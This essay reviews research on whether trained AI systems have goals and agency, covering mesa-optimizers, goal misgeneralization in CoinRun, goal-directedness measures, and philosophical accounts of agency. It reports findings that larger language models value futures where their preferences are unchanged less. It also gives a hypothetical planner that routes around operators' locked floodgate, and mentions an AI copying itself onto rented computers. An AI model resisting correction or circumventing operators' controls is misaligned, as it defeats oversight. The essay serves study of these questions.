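The pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed. A forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* summarises his view as "reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms". Some methods learn to predict rewards and use those predictions to choose actions. Even a model-free method could produce a network that had learned to do this internally, if doing so scored well. So the arithmetic shows only that selection by reward needn't produce a system that seeks reward. Much of the disagreement comes from using "reward" to mean both a signal that updates an agent and whatever the agent is trying to achieve, two things that de Font Reaulx separates in slides on natural agency.

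### Habits, a different goal or the same goal

If the objective function is used only in training, something else must explain why the trained system behaves well, and there are several candidates. Hubinger and colleagues begin by distinguishing what a system is *optimized* to do from what it *optimizes for*. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

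On the first account, training produces only a collection of habits. The trained floodgate program would in effect be a large table listing a gate position for each depth. Hubinger and colleagues think most living things are like this. In their view, a plant follows rules of thumb that evolution selected, without trying to achieve anything.

On another account, training leaves an optimizer whose goal differs from the training objective. Such a controller might contain a model of the reservoir, run it forward for each possible gate position and choose the position with the best predicted result, judged by whatever standard training happened to leave in the network. Hubinger and colleagues call the system a *mesa-optimizer* and its standard a *mesa-objective*. They imagine a program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical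 scores in training, so training doesn't select for one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the program might go skilfully to the furniture. Their example from nature is humans, whom evolution selected for passing on genes but who sometimes decide not to have children.

The remaining account is that the optimizer's goal matches the training objective, in which case the program goes to the blue door.

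On an ordinary day, these controllers all open the gate at about 3.0 metres, so nobody at the dam could tell them apart. Suppose a landslide fills half the reservoir, so the water rises twice as fast. A controller made of habits still opens at 3.0 metres, which may now be too late. A planner whose goal matches the score opens earlier if its model accounts for the landslide. The designers wanted to avoid both spills and waste, but a planner that had instead learned to keep the depth far from 3.0 metres might empty the reservoir.

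These accounts can also be true of different parts of one network. In "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), Hubinger and colleagues argued that mesa-optimizers were possible, not that anyone had found one arising by accident. They concede in a footnote that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent goal. Their definition of an optimizer depends on internal structure, so it is hard to tell whether a system is one by watching it. Judged by behaviour alone, they note, even a brick could count as perfectly pursuing the goal of behaving like a brick.

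### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers used video games for the first experiments on whether a learned goal could differ from the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. A program generated the levels, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising them, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

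The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call it *goal misgeneralization* when a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. The term distinguishes this from an ordinary failure, in which a network loses its skills and, for example, falls into a pit.

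The network might have been running to the right, or it might have been heading for the end wall. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the character reached it, it went straight through and carried on. The training method had also produced a second network, the "critic", which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the first. In tests on 950 images, the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. One training run with one reward had thus produced a player that went right and a critic whose estimates were highest beside the wall, and neither had learned to respond to the coin.

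Other games gave similar results. A network trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. In another game, a network was rewarded for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it kept gathering them long after it had enough, and occasionally it got stuck trying to collect the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

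Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the results. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), they found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that let a network learn to go for the coin through further training on the new levels, without any reward information. The researchers knew which coincidence to break because they had created it, so these results do not show that the problem was only careless training. The dam's engineers, by contrast, might train their controller on simulated floods that all happen in spring, give it the date as an input, and never think to test it on a flood in October.

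A set of habits that mostly amount to pressing the right arrow would explain what Langosco and colleagues saw in CoinRun, so their results don't show that the player had an internal goal of going right. They say that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". The player also responded to the coin to some extent, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than a player that couldn't see it would have. The experiments do show that a reward can be exactly what its designers intended while the trained system competently does something else.

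### Putting a number on goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) aims to measure goal-directedness without relying on anyone's impression of a system. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a thing with goals when doing so helps us predict it. The paper defines a system as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it pursues that outcome predicts its behaviour better than chance.

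In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has three parts.

- *The hypothesis.* Give cheese a value of +1 and no cheese −1. A mouse that pursues cheese with reliability β, and is otherwise as random as possible, chooses each direction with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of β times the value. The β that best fits this mouse is ln 2, which makes the odds 2 to ½, or 80 per cent to 20.
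- *Its score.* A prediction that gave probability p to what actually happened earns ln p, so zero is perfect. On average the hypothesis earns 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
- *The comparison.* A fifty-fifty guess earns ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

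The measure was tested on a simple simulated world of 40 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the player towards it. The score fell towards zero as the player's moves were made more random. It also fell as the target was made larger, because hitting a large target is poor evidence of aiming. The measure's most attractive feature is that it treats goal-directedness as a matter of evidence in this way.

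But the measure doesn't distinguish a goal from a habit. If the water at the dam needs releasing on half of all days, and the hand-written rule gets the decision right on 99 days in 100, the rule scores 0.64 out of a possible 0.69 by the same calculation, even though it is one line of code. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a score covers only the conditions in which it was measured and depends on which outcomes the researcher thought of. They say that applying the measure to the text a language model produces wouldn't be very insightful, because every fixed policy looks perfectly directed towards its own outputs. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) suggest a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy would be nearly ideal for many different goals that each reward only a few situations, but they too tested it in toy worlds.

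The philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not want cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. For every goal, a slightly more detailed one fits the same behaviour, so an observer has to pick one. They add that once two mice react to each other, the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out, which is a problem for measuring groups of AI agents.

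A score means nothing until someone has chosen a goal to test, but experiments can show that the choice was wrong. "Get the coin" and "go to the wall" both fitted the CoinRun player's behaviour perfectly during training. The researchers refuted the first by moving the coin and the second by letting the player pass through the wall. As with hypotheses about anything, there will always be other goals that fit the same behaviour and that nobody has yet tested against each other.

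### Language models with a task

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, noticed that earlier measures confuse effort with skill. A weak chess player who loses may have been trying as hard as anyone. They therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using all its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

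If a random tower of two blocks averages 15 centimetres, and a model could build one of 18 centimetres but builds one of 17, its score is 2/3.

To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested its abilities separately. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks whose heights it could measure only with errors of about 10 per cent. It could measure as often as it liked and average the results. The researchers first asked it to find the height of one block, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block that carefully. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four or five blocks.

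Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, then built a poor pair of towers without measuring again. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them.

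The prompt is in one sense responsible for the models' goal-directed behaviour, because the researchers tested only goals that they had put in it. But its wording had a limited effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse, yet even with encouragement it performed far below its ability. Everitt and colleagues also mention the possibility that developers had trained the models to keep their answers short, in which case a model that stops measuring early may be following that training well rather than pursuing its task half-heartedly. The eight models are now several generations old, and the study left out "thinking" models, which kept inventing the environment's replies.

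In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, navigate to a goal square on grids 7 to 15 squares a side, ranging from no walls to a full maze. The model was given the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

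The model made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, as a person might. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. If so, the prompt can't fully explain the model's behaviour, because it gave the model no reason to pick up a key it couldn't use.

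The researchers trained small networks called probes to read the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within a square or two of its true position. On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the imprecise one the probes recovered. After the model had reasoned about the problem, other probes predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best figure for predicting the next five moves in a row was 7 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

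Reading information from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, and a flexible enough reader can find patterns almost anywhere, as the tests on random networks showed. A convincing experiment would change only the goal's position on the internal map and check whether the model moves toward the new position. Arghal and colleagues tried something close to this. They copied in activity from a run in which the goal or the player was somewhere else, but this changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once. They describe the causal link as an open challenge. Their results fit a model that uses a rough map of where the goal is, but they haven't yet ruled out that it chooses its moves in some other way.

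### Language models with preferences

In all these experiments, people supplied the goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the bolder claim that language models have acquired values of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, requiring an answer of A or B. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't look like a preference.

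They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and looked for the values that best predicted the answers by the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap between two values into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50 per cent, and a gap as large as the square root below the line gives 84. If the values predict the answers well, the preferences are coherent.

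This worked better in larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin tosses would produce cycles a quarter of the time. The larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, as a rational chooser should according to economic theory. When asked open questions, such as which painting to rescue from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest measured value more than 60 per cent of the time.

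Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models also placed less value on futures in which their preferences had changed, although the paper says this doesn't show that present models resist such changes.

Coherent choices alone are weak evidence that a system wants anything. If a program always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, its choices never form a cycle. It wouldn't value gambles sensibly, as the models do, so they are doing something more. But a novelist can also say consistently which of two outcomes her villain would prefer, even though the preferences aren't her own, and a model trained to continue text in the character of an assistant could answer in the same way.

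The paper contains a reason to take this objection seriously. To compare the models' politics with those of real people, Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play more than 30 politicians and other political figures, and derived utilities for them too. Because the method also produces utilities for a role, it can't show by itself that any given set of utilities belongs to the model and not to a role. They also found that the larger models' values resembled one another, and suggested that overlapping training data was the cause. That finding is equally consistent with the models sharing values and with their having learned to play the same role from the same data.

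Preferences expressed in role-play can still be harmful, because if a company deploys a model that stays in character all day, the character's preferences predict what the model will do. It matters more whether the preferences persist when the role changes, and whether they affect the model's actions as well as its answers. A model that chooses a painting in reply to a question has only given an answer, since nobody receives anything as a result.

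### What follows for the supplied objective

Step 3 of the sceptical argument is false as it stands. In CoinRun, people supplied a reward for collecting coins, but training produced a player that ran past the coins to a place nobody had asked it to go. Its behaviour tended towards that outcome in level after level, so optimisation can produce goal-directed behaviour, in the sense defined above, directed at a goal other than the one supplied. A critic can still object that such a goal isn't the system's own, since people chose the levels and the training method, but that is different from saying they chose the goal.

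The claim that such systems contain a represented goal and use it to choose their actions is an inference. The evidence is suggestive in the grid world and thin for the values in *Utility Engineering*, and a collection of habits can still explain the agent's behaviour in CoinRun. The critics therefore have good reason to be sceptical when someone infers what a model secretly wants from its stated preferences.

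The answer matters to the man downstream. Suppose the operators lock the floodgate shut for repairs while he is fishing. If the trained controller is a set of habits, it will keep sending the same useless voltage to the motor. If it plans, and is also connected to the turbines and the spillway, it may find another way to let the water out.

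## Whether software can be an agent

Suppose the trained controller does plan, and that when the operators lock the floodgate, it lets the water out through the turbines. A sceptic can still deny that the controller has acted, because the engineers wanted the water kept down and the controller only carried out their wish by an unexpected route. This is step 4 of the sceptical argument, that a supplied objective yields no agency.

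Whether step 4 is true depends on what agency requires, and we can test a machine against each rival account.

### Predicting a thing by its goals

Dennett's account sets the weakest requirements for agency. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We take the *physical stance* when we work from its materials and the laws of physics. We take the *design stance* when we assume it will do what its makers built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat it as having beliefs and goals, and expect it to do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. People who play chess against a computer take the intentional stance because they could never work through its voltages in time to make a move. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has goals,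 and that having goals requires nothing more.

A thermostat barely qualifies as an agent. We can say that it wants the room at 21 degrees and believes the room is colder, but "it switches on below 21" predicts the same behaviour with less effort. A chess program's moves, by contrast, are far easier to predict if we attribute beliefs and wants to it.

The observer doesn't control how well the predictions turn out, so this doesn't make agency a matter of the observer's attitude, as one might object. Someone who bets on the computer's next move by assuming that it is trying to win will win money from someone who refuses to assume this, whatever either of them believes about machines.

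In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object to relying on behaviour at all, because the best poker player at the table can lose through bad cards, and two systems that behave alike may work differently inside. They instead sort systems into three classes. A Class I system has no memory and only reacts to each input. A Class II system also responds to past inputs, but by a fixed rule. A Class III system changes its rule through its own activity. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III doesn't guarantee agency.

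The paper places thermostats in Class I, but this looks wrong by its own definitions. In a Class I system, an observer who knows the rule can work out the input from the output, apart from some noise, and nobody can work out a room's temperature from the fact that the heating is on. The paper also lists "bang-bang" (ordinary on/off) thermostats under Class II. Either way, a thermostat falls short of Class III. So does a floodgate controller with fixed weights, even one that plans well enough to cope with a landslide in the reservoir, so Class III seems too strict a condition for agency.

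### If the motor ran backwards

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter could test for this. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

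0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. So it heads right.

If the experimenter instead usually puts the cheese on the left, the probability that it is on the right falls to 0.1. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will head left. It should also head left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four, because heading left is then the best way to end up on the right. A mouse with only a habit of heading right would head right in every case. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that uses experiments like these to work out which parts of a system are decisions and what those decisions are for.

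An engineer could run the experiment at the dam by reversing the motor's wires, so that the signal that used to raise the gate now lowers it. When the water rises, the hand-written program will keep sending the same signal and hold the gate shut. The trained program will do the same because its weights no longer change.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict about a thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room. The thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues also count reinforcement learning as an agent while it is running, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

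This is probably the best support that step 4 gets from computer science, since it attributes a thermostat's purpose to its designers. But the thermostat fails the test because it can't adapt, not because somebody else chose its objective. The trained controller could adapt if the engineers let it keep learning at the dam, with the same score as before. After some days of poor results, it would learn that its signals now worked backwards and reverse them. It would then pass the test even though the engineers had supplied its entire objective.

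A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its weights are usually fixed, like the controller's, but it reads the results of its actions. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell a human that an action now has a different effect. It is also easy to tell a language model. If its instructions say that the "delete" command now only hides a file, it will probably look for another way to delete the file. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested fetched a key when it needed one, but sometimes also when it didn't. So such agents adapt to some changes and not to others. Whether they change their policy depends on whether "policy" means the fixed weights or the agent's behavior after it reads about the change.

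### Learning from consequences

Computer scientists routinely call reinforcement-learning systems "agents" but rarely use the word for supervised-learning systems, which learn from examples labelled with the right answers. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends this usage. He argues that both kinds of system meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But reinforcement learning also takes account of what an output leads to. According to Butlin, it therefore produces systems that use the effects of their outputs on their later inputs to do well over a series of interactions.

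Suppose the engineers had trained a second controller to copy ten years of decisions by a human operator, and it also opens the gate at about 3.0 metres, like the one trained on the score. By Butlin's test, only the controller trained on the score is an agent. It opens the gate because doing so in training led to less flooding later, whereas the copy opens it because the operator did.

That is a sensible distinction between two explanations, but it has the odd consequence that if both kinds of training happened to produce exactly the same weights, one controller would be an agent and its physical duplicate wouldn't. Anyone who thinks agency depends on what a system can do now will find this hard to accept. A defender could reply that what a thing is often depends on its history. For example, a mark in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, even if the wind could have left the same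 shape.

By this test, a language model can become an agent partway through its training. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in existing text, and its guesses don't affect what it reads next. They may then train it with reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, where each action changes the situation the model has to respond to next.

Butlin thinks that agency comes in several forms. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Some also use a model of their environment to search through possible actions before choosing, and he says it is reasonable to describe these as acting for reasons. One example would be a controller that uses its model to predict that waiting would flood the road by Thursday, and so opens the gate on Tuesday.

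*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent as anything, natural or artificial, that can model what would happen if it acted in one way or another. Stockfish does very well by this standard, since it examines the consequences of millions of moves it never makes. A bacterium does badly, unless we stretch "model" to cover any mechanism that evolved to suit what usually happens next.

### What a bacterium has

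Biologists who study agency tend to disagree with this view. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for agency.

- *Individuality.* The system marks itself off from its surroundings, so an observer doesn't have to decide where it ends.
- *A source of activity.* The system drives some of its dealings with its surroundings. A leaf in the wind doesn't.
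- *Norms of its own.* The system regulates what it does by a standard that it can fail to meet, and the standard comes from the system itself. A tremor starts in a person's own body, but it isn't something she does, because she isn't regulating it by any standard.

A bacterium meets all three. It builds its own membrane, uses energy from its food to swim, and dies if it can't find enough to eat. Going hungry is bad for the bacterium itself, whereas when a thermostat fails to keep a room warm, that is bad only for the people in the room.

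Jaeger draws on this work to argue that algorithms differ from living things in three fundamental ways. The first is that living things continuously make their own parts and boundary, which biologists call *autopoiesis*. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the regulated chemistry inside the cell. That chemistry depends on a membrane and on proteins that pump substances across it, and metabolism makes those too. Each process maintains the conditions that the others need. A candle flame also keeps itself going by using up fuel, but it doesn't make the wick it depends on.

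In Jaeger's view, this gives every organism the goal of continuing to exist, which nobody assigned to it and which requires no thought or intention. A cell has to work constantly to avoid falling apart, whereas people can store an algorithm, erase it and load it again years later without changing how it performs.

The second difference is that symbols and matter are more closely linked in cells than in computers. A stretch of DNA specifies the sequence of a protein, but the protein works only after it has folded, a physical process that the DNA doesn't specify. The cell also has to read DNA to make the enzymes that read DNA, as if a computer's tape had to build the head that reads it. Engineers keep software and hardware as separate as they can, so software depends on somebody else to provide its sensors and motors.

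The third difference is between what Jaeger, following the statistician Leonard Savage, calls small and large worlds. In a small world, every problem has a starting point, a target and a definite set of possible steps, as in chess. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and an animal has to work out what the problem is before it can solve it. He argues that no search procedure can work out what the problem is, because someone must decide what is relevant before the search can begin. He concludes that algorithms imitate agency but never have it, and predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biology laboratory.

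The first difference is real, and no current AI system is close to removing it. Language models don't make the chips they run on. Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-producing systems, but he argues that such a simulation must leave something out.

The second difference is real too, but Jaeger infers too much from it. He writes that AI algorithms will go on "relying on human beings to mediate their effect on the world". People had to connect the floodgate controller to its motor, but only once, and nobody was mediating the program's effect on the water when the sensor failed.

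The third difference is the least convincing. Everything a language model reads is a string of symbols from a fixed list, so its world is small in a formal sense. But a request to make a letter sound less pompous doesn't specify a target state, and current models handle many requests like that well. The model that fetched a useless key made just the sort of mistake about relevance that Jaeger would expect, but animals make such mistakes too, as when moths circle lamps. His own example also weakens his case. He says a bacterium can tell food from poison because it has evolved mechanisms for doing so. In that case, the bacterium inherited its ability to pick out what is relevant from natural selection. It is hard to see why this counts in the bacterium's favour if the abilities a program acquires through training count for nothing.

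### A rescue robot and a clock

Cronin reaches a similar view from chemistry. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that people make the decisions in AI and that the only embodied intelligence he knows of is in chemistry and brains. He is best known for *assembly theory*, which measures an object's complexity by the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it, if pieces already built can be reused. The string ABABABAB takes three steps: join A to B, join AB to AB, and join ABAB to ABAB. Adding one letter at a time would take seven.

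A single object that takes many steps to make could still be a fluke, but if there are many copies, something must be producing them. Cronin says that "there must be a process encoded somewhere in physical reality" then, and gives a cell and a Tesla factory as examples.

The theory encourages people to look for whatever made a complicated object. Someone who found the same file of weights on thousands of computers would be right to infer that it had makers. But knowing where an object came from doesn't settle who controls it now. For example, the factory installed a Tesla's brakes, but it doesn't decide when the car should brake on a particular road.

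In October 2024 Cronin debated Liron Shapira, a podcast host who thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. They discussed whether a rescue robot has intent and how it compares with a clock in that respect (Doom Debates, *Lee Cronin vs. Liron Shapira*, 2024).

A robot and a clock are useful to compare because people made both for a purpose. Suppose the robot goes into a collapsed building to bring out a trapped woman. If rubble blocks the stairs, it tries a window, and if she has crawled into another room, it follows her voice. A clock with jammed hands doesn't try another way to show the time. If having intent means adjusting one's behaviour until a certain result comes about, the robot has intent and the clock doesn't, and the robot can have it even though people built it.

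But "intent" can also mean that the result matters to whoever intends it. In that sense, the robot seems to have no more intent than the clock, since it loses nothing if the woman dies. Cronin's position is much stronger with this meaning, but we need the other meaning to predict where the robot will go next.

### Goals that came from outside

Cronin, Jaeger and Fortnow all argue that because people supply a program's objective, data and prompt, its goals belong to those people and not to the program. Fortnow describes goal-seeking in an AI system as a property of its training.

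Fortnow also explains why he thinks people are tempted to see more than that. *Rice's theorem*, a result in the theory of computing, rules out any general procedure for determining from a program's code whether its output has a given nontrivial property. Even a machine that follows simple instructions can therefore be impossible to understand from its code, and Fortnow rightly warns in Computational Complexity against treating our failure to understand it as evidence that it has desires. But one of his readers pointed out that the theorem also gives us a reason to use Dennett's intentional stance, because we may have to predict what a program will do from its apparent goals if we can't work it out from its code.

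A simpler problem with the argument from origin is that explaining where a behaviour came from can't by itself show that the behaviour isn't action. A guide dog stops at kerbs because somebody trained it to, but stopping is still something the dog does.

Human beings didn't choose their basic drives either. Thirst, fear and sexual desire came from evolution, and many of their other goals came from parents and neighbours. If a goal must originate within a system to be its own, people have hardly any goals of their own.

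In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett imagines that you want to live to see the 25th century, and the only way is to spend the intervening time in a freezing capsule that must be kept powered and safe for four hundred years. You put the capsule inside a large robot that can move about, look for energy and avoid threats. Because you can't foresee what the robot will meet, you have to build it to make its own plans. A sceptic will say that the robot only ever has your purposes, however clever its plans become. By the same reasoning, your purposes are your genes', since biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe animals as machines that genes have built to carry themselves into the next generation. Dennett accepts this and concludes that all purposes are derived in this way.

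Unlike an AI company, evolution doesn't want anything, so the drives it gave humans don't belong to anybody else. But if parents could choose all of their daughter's drives before her birth, and gave her a passion for music, she would still practise the piano because she wanted to. Training also doesn't always produce what the trainers wanted. Nobody wanted the CoinRun player to run past the coin to the wall, so it is hard to say on whose behalf it did so.

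The best counter-reply no longer relies on origins. In *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) consider the objection that training "grows" an AI system much as nature grows an animal. They answer that training only adjusts numbers on existing hardware to reduce an error somebody else defined, whereas an embryo builds its own body. An organism's drive to survive is part of what it is. A data centre also consumes energy, but its hardware has no interest in whether the algorithm survives.

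On this view, evolution explains how a bacterium came to seek sugar, but the goal is the bacterium's own because it will die if it fails. No current program is in that position. If an agent is a being for which things can go well or badly, this is a good reason to deny that software is an agent.

Self-maintenance is less useful for deciding which goals count as an agent's own. People go on hunger strike, and soldiers throw themselves on grenades. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives or other members of the species, and says that suicide takes considerable effort. But a hunger striker is acting as clearly as anyone does, and her goal may have nothing to do with relatives. Jaeger could say that only a self-maintaining being can take up such a goal. That may be true, but the examples so far don't prove it. Every known hunger striker was alive, which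 leaves open whether something that doesn't maintain itself could do the same.

### Where a program ends

Bekkers and Ciaunica also argue that software has no boundary of its own. Every physical boundary decays unless something renews it, and they hold that only autopoiesis can maintain a distinct one, as it constantly does in a cell. They say that a running AI system is continuous with its hardware and the power grid, and that only the lines people draw separate it from them. They insist that their argument doesn't simply favour carbon-based life, because an artificial system that made its own parts from raw matter would qualify, though a robot that repaired itself with parts from a factory wouldn't.

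The argument has some force when we try to count AI agents. If the 700 or so agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model with different messages in their memories, we could also call them one agent in 700 places. Biology usually settles such questions for bacteria, but nothing comparable settles them here. Software therefore fails the condition of individuality that Barandiaran and his colleagues set.

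But Bekkers and Ciaunica are mainly concerned with consciousness. The boundary matters to them because they think it makes something a subject of experience. They rely on a theory in which experience is the basic stuff of the universe and a living body is how a subject looks from outside. Someone who rejects that theory can accept what they say about boundaries without drawing their conclusion. They also don't deny that AI could be an agent in a weaker sense. When discussing risk, they write that a superintelligence without biology would be "a powerful agent" free of the ethical constraints that come from shared vulnerability.

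They also contrast living subjects, whose inner lives are private, with AI, whose code anyone can inspect in full. This describes trained networks poorly, because people who have the file and can read every weight still can't tell from the weights what the network will do.

### Four systems compared

The table applies the tests to four systems, including a chess program that searches ahead. Most entries extend an account to a case its authors don't discuss, so some are open to argument.

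| Test | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program | Language-model agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: does it help to predict the system by its goals? | Barely | Yes | Yes, greatly | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Not without its designers | Mostly not without further evolution | Only if someone gives it the new rules | Yes, for some changes that it can read about |
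| Kagan and colleagues: does its own activity change its rules? (necessary, not sufficient) | No | Yes | Usually not | Arguable |
| Butlin: did it learn from the consequences of its outputs? | No | Probably not | If reinforcement learning produced it | If reinforcement learning was part of its training |
| *Agency as a functional kind*: can it model what its actions would lead to? | No | Not in the usual sense | Yes | Probably, to some extent |
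| Barandiaran and colleagues, and Jaeger: does it make itself and have norms of its own? | No | Yes | No | No |

The bacterium's result in the second row may be surprising. A bacterium passes the third test because it adjusts its sensitivity to sugar as it swims. But if sugar became poisonous, an individual bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it, and only its descendants would change. By this test, a bacterium needs evolution to change what it pursues, much as a thermostat needs its designers to change what it does.

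An adult human passes every test in the table, which may be why people seldom notice that "agent" has several meanings until they apply the word to something else. The chess program and the bacterium get nearly opposite results. The tests that the language-model agent passes or partly passes matter most for predicting what a system will do next. The last test is more relevant to whether anything can be good or bad for the system.

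None of these accounts supports the claim in step 4 that a supplied objective rules out agency. When the chess program and the language-model agent count as agents, they do so with objectives that people gave them. They fail the biological test because they don't make themselves, and they would still fail it if they chose their own objectives. Biologists have engineered bacteria to swim towards chemicals that the bacteria would otherwise ignore. Those bacteria have a supplied goal, but they still feed and maintain themselves, so Jaeger has no reason to stop calling them agents. The sceptic has a stronger case for the rest of step 4, which denies that software acts *for itself*. If that means acting for its own good, current software doesn't do so on the biological accounts.

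### Machines that feed themselves

Hossaini starts from the same biology as Jaeger but reaches a more worrying conclusion. Evolution produced agents that feed and reproduce themselves billions of years before it produced much intelligence, so he thinks engineers could also build such agents without giving them much intelligence.

Hossaini points out that researchers have already built some of the pieces. Bees can solve counting tasks without a concept of number by flying past the objects in a particular pattern, and researchers have made digital models of bees that do the same. In 1998, a crude robot with a simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and recognise objects, and its poor eyesight and memory made the problem easier. Hossaini writes that if a machine like that could also make its own replacements, it could spread as destructively as zebra mussels, an invasive shellfish.

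He therefore wants engineering standards to restrict machines that collect energy directly from their surroundings. He also proposes a "Search for Emergent Agency on the Internet", which would look for unexplained flows of energy and information, much as astronomers listen for aliens. Jaeger thinks that self-making machines would need new materials and a new kind of computer, and that neither is on the way. On present evidence, Jaeger seems to be right about fully self-making machines, because a machine that made its own chips from raw materials would have to reproduce an entire industry.

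Hossaini's proposals have a different weakness because they treat gathering energy as self-making. A solar-powered garden light gathers energy directly from its surroundings, but it is no closer to being alive than a plug-in lamp. An AI agent that copied itself onto rented computers would use electricity that somebody had paid for, so an energy audit might find nothing unusual.

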